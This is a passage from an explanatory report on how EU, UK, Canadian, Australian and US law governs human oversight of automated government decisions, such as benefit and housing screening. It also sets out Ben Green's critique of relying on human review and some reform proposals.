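The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the text as amended in July 2026, says that suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

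- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The housing screen would therefore have to let officials grant an application despite a red label and show them some information about the label's limits. It is less clear whether "Refuse" could remain the default. The article doesn't mention defaults, and the office could point out that officials are free to change this one. A critic could answer that the default encourages the over-reliance the article warns about.

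The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this is binding yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it:

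| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

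A benefits office that installs a system before December 2027 can have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. The extra time applies to each model of system, so an office could install a copy in 2028 and still have until 2030 if the same unchanged model was already in use elsewhere before the rule began.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

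The idea already appeared in 2020 guidance from the British data protection regulator, which said that a human "rubber-stamp" did not take a decision outside Article 22 (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The 2025 Act wrote this principle into statute but also relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions. The EU bans them unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now allows most of them if the organisation informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

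In Lyon, the 20-second refusal might be unlawful unless a statute authorised it. In Leeds, it might also legally count as automated but still be permissible, as long as the applicant got those safeguards.

The two tests can also produce different results for the same official. Suppose an official reads every file for ten minutes but almost always follows the label. In the UK, that reading is good evidence of meaningful involvement. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the label could still count as the decision if the official draws strongly on it.

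### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. An agency first answers a long questionnaire, and its score places the system at one of four levels. In the 2021 version, which Green quotes in part, the human role depended on the level:

| Level | Expected impact | Human role |
|---|---|---|
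| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide alone |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must intervene at set points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | As for level III |

This approach reserves officials' time for the decisions that can do the most harm. But the agency that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, which is itself a score sheet with thresholds. Under the scoring scheme of the early 2020s, level III began just above 50% of the maximum impact score. If an agency scored at least 80% on the questions about safeguards, the scheme cut its impact score by 15%. A system at 55% would fall to about 47%, placing it at level II, and would no longer need a human decision.

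The 2021 wording also required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV but did not specify how carefully, so the official who presses "Confirm" after 20 seconds arguably meets that requirement.

### Fettering discretion

Common-law countries such as England, Canada and Australia had a rule against this kind of deference long before computers. If a statute gives an official discretion, the official may follow a general policy but must remain willing to consider an exception. Refusing to consider exceptions is called fettering discretion.

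The standard English case dates from 1970. The Board of Trade could give companies grants towards new equipment but refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the policy because the Board was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

By that standard, the housing office may use a red label and even a default. It would probably fetter its discretion if managers told staff to refuse every application with a red label, or if the program gave them no way to grant one. An official also needs somewhere to record an unusual fact and enough time to read about it. The rule against fettering doesn't apply when the statute leaves no discretion, as with a fixed fine for a given speed.

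### When a letter is not a decision

A statute may also give a power to a particular official without saying whether a computer can exercise it. Some Australian laws address this. The social security legislation, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. Pintarich owed the Australian tax office a large sum. An officer entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter saying the office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January 2015. Pintarich paid, but the office then said it had sent the letter by mistake and that he owed more interest.

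Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the officer had never considered waiving the interest. The third, Justice Kerr, disagreed, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to adapt as agencies increasingly use machines to make decisions.

The GDPR gives people extra protection when a decision involves no human thought, but in *Pintarich* the absence of human thought left the taxpayer with no decision to rely on. The facts were unusual, since the officer had used the wrong template, but the majority's reasoning could also make it harder to challenge an automated refusal, because one of the main routes to judicial review in Australia applies to "decisions" and an agency might argue that it hadn't made one.

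### When software becomes a rule

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. But federal agencies must usually give public notice and invite comments before they adopt a binding rule, and Talbert argues that this duty may extend to some software. The argument applies where three conditions hold:

- Officials must use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
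- Its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases.
- That design also shapes the official record that courts review.

Talbert considers the condition about the record to be the most important limit on the argument. If eCAT, the program for disability claims, has no place to enter a lawful argument, judges can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to make it.

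Federal law exempts procedural rules from notice and comment. Talbert accepts that arranging a workflow is procedural, but a design that determines what counts as a complete justification can embody a value judgement. The design also applies to every case in advance, and the examiner cannot adjust it. An agency could still argue that such tools only organise procedure, because the five questions in eCAT come from an existing regulation and an examiner still decides each claim.

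That reply is convincing if the software blocks a lawful argument, but weaker if examiners can put the argument in a free-text box. Talbert cites no court that has treated an interface as a rule. Talbert's other example, the removal of "release" from ICE's risk software, has a similar problem. Talbert says ICE eliminated an outcome, but ICE removed only a recommendation, and officers could still release people. Talbert also suggests that software can be binding if it merely makes a lawful result harder to reach. This would cover ICE's change, but it might also cover any program that makes officials type a reason for an override.

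Under the proposed remedy, agencies would disclose the main features that control the order of steps, the available options and the record, but not the source code. They would consider notice and comment only for major changes.

In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) say agencies should notify the public before deciding whether to adopt a system. They also say that software must never displace the criteria in the law. If the legal test for a treatment is "medical necessity", a patient must be able to rely on relevant facts that the program didn't consider. Their proposals built on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

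In April 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance to federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Having an official press "Confirm" would therefore not exempt a federal version of the housing tool. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

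### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many of these rules assume that a person can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, concluded that most of the evidence suggests people can't. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight.

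None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but Green found that they generally wanted overseers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all the relevant information. In the studies Green reviews, people who could disagree often did so badly. Explanations could increase their trust in wrong advice. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. People also gave more weight to whatever the algorithm measured. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were.

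Green also thinks it is unreasonable to ask staff to check an algorithm's predictions, when agencies often adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do. The rules can also be contradictory. In *State v. Loomis*, the court allowed a risk score on the understanding that it hadn't changed the sentence, even though a score can only improve sentencing if it changes some sentences.

The argument against relying on staff to oversee an algorithm is strongest when they have the same information as the algorithm. Green acknowledges an exception in the study of Allegheny County's call workers, who had facts that the faulty tool lacked. Human oversight can therefore work when officials know something the tool doesn't, but a law can't give them that knowledge by requiring a person to approve the result.

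Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable and shift the blame for their mistakes. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Better checking might have prevented that arrest, but Green argues that it wouldn't justify using the technology to watch the city's Black residents.

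### Approval before use

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the role of the software would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
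| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

If housing support depended only on an income limit and the agency had reliable wage data, software could decide most applications. People should decide if support depended on whether the applicant was "vulnerable", and the agency could add a score only after showing that the score improved their decisions. Green suggests testing for this improvement in experiments, first with members of the public and then with officials. The agency would publish its case for using the score, which would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

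This would shift responsibility to the people who choose the tool. The April 2025 memorandum includes the testing and the written assessment, but leaves approval within the agency. But Green's plan has practical weaknesses. Experiments can't fully reproduce a heavy caseload or the fear of blame, and councillors may be no better than caseworkers at judging a model. A small agency that can't afford the tests would have to keep its existing procedure, which may be worse than the tool.

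### Proposals for stronger oversight in public benefits

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) accept much of this evidence but still want humans involved in individual benefit decisions. At one point they cite Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of Green's conclusion. Elsewhere they describe the research more accurately, and their proposals address several of the weaknesses Green identified.

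They want agencies to state whether an official can overrule the software completely or only adjust its result within a set margin. Staffing should rise with the number of automated decisions. Officials should see the original data beside the software's output, and managers should investigate if the override rate suddenly drops. If a program keeps underestimating the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the program instead of leaving caseworkers to fix each case.

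Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that agencies experiment with showing the advice only after officials have made their own judgement. They cite research in which wrong advice did less harm when shown this way, and Green considers the idea promising too. On the housing screen, the official would read the file and record a provisional answer before the red label appeared. But people who have already made up their minds may also ignore good advice. Reading every file first takes time, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies hope for.

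Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree with Green that an agency should first ask whether it needs an algorithm at all. They disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work, and keep the tool out of use, until the agency proves otherwise. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would allow appropriate uses with human oversight and keep checking whether the oversight works.

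They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when a lack of timely oversight delays decisions. A housing office under that rule would have to grant applications it didn't have the staff to review, which would give it a strong reason to hire more reviewers.
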